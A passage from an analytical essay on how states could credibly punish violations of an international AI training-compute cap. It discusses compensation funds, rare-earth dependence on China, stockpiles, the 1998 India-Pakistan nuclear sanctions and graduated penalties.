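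A dispute over rare earths would probably be more like the Iranian case. If China cut off the whole coalition, its members would bid against one another for the output of a few other suppliers.

The losses were also very uneven, and were heaviest in small countries near Russia. Chowdhry and colleagues calculated the size of a fund that would have evened them out. It would have paid Lithuania 0.65 percent of its national income and Latvia 0.31 percent. The total would have been about $4.9 billion, including $2.7 billion from the United States. The published version of the study puts the total at $4.8 billion, according to the University of Würzburg's *Economists reveal the costs of sanctions* (2024). That is cheap, but the 2014 sanctions spared Russian gas, and a fund for a serious dispute with China would have to be far larger.

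Compensation can win over a reluctant member if the group as a whole gains from acting. Suppose a ban on chipmaking machines needs three countries. The United States would gain 30 and lose 12, Japan would gain 15 and lose 13, and the Netherlands would gain 6 and lose 16. The Dutch would refuse, and the ban would fail. If the United States paid them 11, all three would gain overall. The payment would have to be binding in advance, because the United States would be tempted to pay less once the Dutch had stopped their sales.

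Drezner notes that Cha also wants a compensation fund. He doubts that governments have the political will for the plan, and he expects that Beijing would test such a coalition at least once. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2023) argues that an American threat to escalate would soon lose credibility. It adds that the countries China targets probably don't want the United States to retaliate, because they are mostly small and would suffer most from any escalation.

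Saori Katada, a specialist in Asian political economy, adds that most Asian economies don't want to name China as an enemy and that companies find ways around sanctions. In *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It*, Katada (2026) also notes that China rarely announces its coercion, which makes it hard to decide when the pact should apply. That decision would be easier under an AI cap, because inspectors would report a particular training run. But China could still disguise its retaliation against a member as a customs delay.

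### Depending less on the violator

A punishing state can also reduce the harm that retaliation would do to it. A stockpile lowers its sensitivity, because factories can keep working for some months after a supplier stops selling. New mines, refineries and factories lower its vulnerability, but they take years to build.

In 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals. Two commodity traders, Glencore and Mercuria, are committing $1 billion to buy and store minerals for it (Baskaran, *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*, 2026). In mid-October the company that runs the reserve was about to choose its first dozen or so manufacturers and lend them up to $1 billion to buy materials (金融界, *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款*, 2026). At that point the reserve probably still held mostly money. The defence industry complains that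 government-backed buying could make scarce materials more expensive (MiningMX, *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn*, 2026). China could also refuse export licences to buyers it suspected of stockpiling.

Some new American plants opened in 2026, but they are small. A recycling plant in Arizona that can process 25,000 tonnes of old components a year opened in September (Arnoldi's *Cyclic Materials starts commercial operation of rare earths recovery facility in Arizona* (2026)), but only part of that weight is rare earths. USA Rare Earth sold the first magnets from its Oklahoma factory the same month. It plans to add a line in the second quarter of 2027 that would raise its target to 1,200 tonnes a year (EconoTimes' *USA Rare Earth Targets Stillwater Line 1b Addition for Q2 2027* (2026)), an amount China exported in about six days of December 2025.

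The forecasts for 2030 are better. S&P Global's *Funding boom could cause longer-term 'glut,' analysts say* (2026) puts American magnet capacity at nearly 32,000 tonnes a year, presumably including unfinished factories. A Reuters analysis in Vinachem's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025) found the United States on course to meet about 95 percent of its demand by 2030, but that forecast covers only four of the seventeen rare earths and assumes that every project finishes on time. China will probably keep control of the heavy rare earths, which it placed under export licensing in April 2025. *Controlled scarcity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Washington as paying for a parallel supply chain inside one company, MP Materials, while China tightens its control over the materials that matter most for weapons and high-performance motors.

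American allies are much further behind. According to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, existing and planned plants outside China will meet only about half of other countries' demand for mined rare earths by 2035, a quarter of their demand for refined ones and less than a fifth of their demand for magnets. Industrial Info Resources (2026) cites the agency's estimate that closing the gap would take about $60 billion over ten years. Washington might therefore be ready to risk a mineral cut-off years before Tokyo or Berlin, which would make joint punishment harder to arrange.

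Japan shows how quickly a determined country can reduce its dependence on a supplier. After China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan cut its reliance on Chinese rare earths from over 90 percent to between 50 and 60 percent in four years, according to Katada. But half its supply is still a lot to lose, and China thought it worth restricting exports to Japan again in January 2026.

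A larger difficulty is that the target also prepares. China is building its own chips, and RAND lists industrial subsidies and long-term resource contracts among the ways it makes itself harder to punish. In the earlier example, a full trade penalty would do China 100 units of harm, inspectors catch 80 percent of breaches, and a response is only 20 percent likely, so the expected penalty is 16. Suppose that after five years the United States has found other mineral supplies, and a response is 90 percent likely. If China has meanwhile found other chips and customers, reducing the harm from the penalty to 25 units, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 25, or 18. That is almost the same as before, though both countries would have spent a great deal of money.

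The United States can limit this problem by replacing mainly the Chinese goods, such as magnets, whose loss would make retaliation painful. Buying fewer Chinese toys and phones would mostly leave China with less to lose. But even a narrow programme gives Beijing a reason to break the cap before 2030 if it can see that its hold on minerals will weaken by then.

### Automatic penalties

A law or treaty can specify a penalty in advance and require it to begin once a certain event occurs. This commits a government to punishing, because officials no longer have to decide to do it. Anyone who wants to avoid the economic cost has to change the law openly, after the penalty has started.

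In 1994 Congress passed such a law for nuclear tests. If a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers exploded a nuclear device, the president had to end most aid, arms sales and government credit to it, and stop American banks from lending to its government. The president could delay the sanctions for thirty days but could not waive them. The law was first used in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*.

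| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 May 1998 | India tested five devices, and Clinton ordered sanctions on 13 May |
| 28–30 May 1998 | Pakistan tested six, and Clinton ordered sanctions on 30 May |
| 14 July 1998 | A new law exempted farm credits until the end of September 1999 |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress let the president waive many of the sanctions for a year |
| 1 December 1998 | Clinton used the waiver for several trade, finance and military training programmes |
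| October 1999 | Congress removed the time limit on waivers |
| After 11 September 2001 | President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions under the law |

The trigger itself worked very well. Clinton imposed sanctions within two days of each country's first test and didn't use the thirty-day delay.

The penalty began to weaken when it affected American farmers. The law stopped the government credits that Pakistan used to buy wheat, though it did not ban food sales. Pakistan was about to buy 365,000 tonnes, and bids closed on 15 July. According to Rediff's *US senate exempts agriculture credits from sanctions* (1998), 37 percent of the wheat grown in the Pacific Northwest had gone to Pakistan the year before. The Senate voted 98 to 0 for an exemption, which became law the day before the deadline. Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Signing the Agriculture Export Relief Act of 1998*, said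 farmers should not be the "unintended victims" of a law against nuclear proliferation.

This was self-deterrence by Congress instead of the president. The exemption's supporters reasonably argued that Pakistan would have bought its wheat from Australia, Canada or France instead, so the sanction would have hurt American farmers without doing Pakistan much harm. Still, Congress took only about six weeks to pass the exemption, and the market at stake was fairly small. It would face far heavier lobbying over an automatic penalty that stopped Boeing from selling aircraft to China.

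The law also failed to deter nuclear tests. India knew about it and tested anyway, and Pakistan tested two weeks after seeing Washington impose the sanctions on India. Both were determined to keep their nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998). The original law also had no procedure for lifting the sanctions, so neither country could have ended them by giving way.

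An automatic penalty works only if officials can't avoid triggering it. India and Pakistan announced their nuclear tests, so nobody could dispute that they had happened. In the ring magnet case of 1996, the law required a finding that China had acted "willfully", and American officials avoided imposing the penalty by deciding that they lacked proof. An AI treaty would do better to rely on a measurable threshold and the inspectors' own finding, regardless of what a government knew or intended.

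The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure that could be useful in other treaties. After a complaint, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member couldn't use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. But China and Russia refused to recognise them, and an AI agreement among peers would have no higher authority to make its members comply.

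### Small steps agreed in advance

States could instead agree on penalties that start mild and become harsher if the breach continues. Each step adds only a small loss for the governments imposing it, and having a list saves weeks of argument over what would be proportionate.

A milder penalty would help most with small breaches. In the earlier example, China exceeds the cap in ten small steps, each of which does the United States 4 units of harm. Imposing the penalty would do the United States 15 units of harm, so the United States never responds. If it had a milder penalty that did it only 3 units of harm, it would punish the first step.

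But China might accept a mild penalty and carry on. If it gains 6 units from each step and the penalty does it 5 units of harm, it will accept the penalty ten times and still come out ahead. Doubling the penalty after the first offence would do China 10 units of harm and should make it stop. But doubling might also raise the penalty's harm to the United States from 3 units to 6, which is more than the 4 units of harm from that one step. To justify the penalty, Washington would then have to count the eight further steps it hoped to prevent. A series of penalties therefore postpones self-deterrence but does not remove it.

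The closest detailed study, *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* (Rosenberg and Tama, 2019), covers sanctions in general. Rosenberg and Tama urge the United States to work out with its allies an "escalation ladder" that ranks economic and military measures by severity, so that a target can tell what each one signals. Like Itskhoki and Ribakova, they think the 2014 sanctions may have kept Russia from going deeper into Ukraine. If they did, the effect had worn off by 2022.

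Rosenberg and Tama also stress that a target must believe it can get a penalty lifted. A state that expects a penalty to last forever has no reason to stop after its first breach. The United States removed 450 people and organisations from its sanctions lists in 2014 but only 52 in 2018, the year it left the nuclear deal with Iran. The drop doesn't prove that Washington was breaking promises, since fewer targets may have met its demands.

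With AI, penalties would also have to escalate quickly. Even a fairly small data centre could reach the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in under six weeks. If governments reviewed the penalty once a month, the violator would probably finish its training run after one mild step and then promise to comply. The penalties should therefore keep rising until the violator has given something up, such as the chips it used, even if the training is over.

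### What could be ready in time

The times below are rough guesses, except that the mineral dates follow the forecasts above.

| Preparation | Most useful role under an AI cap | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| List of graduated steps | Responding to small or early breaches | Months, as part of the treaty negotiations |
| Automatic trigger | Starting the first steps without a new political decision | One to two years, because national parliaments must pass laws |
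| Pact with a compensation fund | Protecting states such as the Netherlands from retaliation | Two years or more |
| Mineral stockpile | Surviving the first months of a cut-off | One to three years |
| New mineral supply | Enduring a long cut-off | About 2030 for most American needs; after 2035 for many allies and perhaps for heavy rare earths |

Graduated sanctions with an automatic first step would suit AI limits best, because governments can write them into the agreement and they don't depend on new mines. The first step should be one that costs the punishing states little, such as closing their rented data centres to the violator. Later steps could require a vote, since few governments would sign a treaty that might automatically start a trade war over an inspector's mistake.

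The pact would need a different design from Cha's, which targets China. Beijing is unlikely to accept an AI cap from states organised to punish only China, and the United States might be the one to break the cap. A fairer pact would protect any state that enforced the cap, including a European country facing American tariffs for doing so. Washington might refuse to join on those terms. Europe could prepare by itself, but it would have to depend less on American weapons and cloud services, and that change would probably take longer than replacing Chinese magnets.

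If the United States and China signed a cap in 2027, American manufacturers would still need Chinese minerals for at least the cap's first two or three years. During that time Washington would probably use only penalties too mild to provoke China into cutting off the minerals, and those are the penalties China could most easily ignore.
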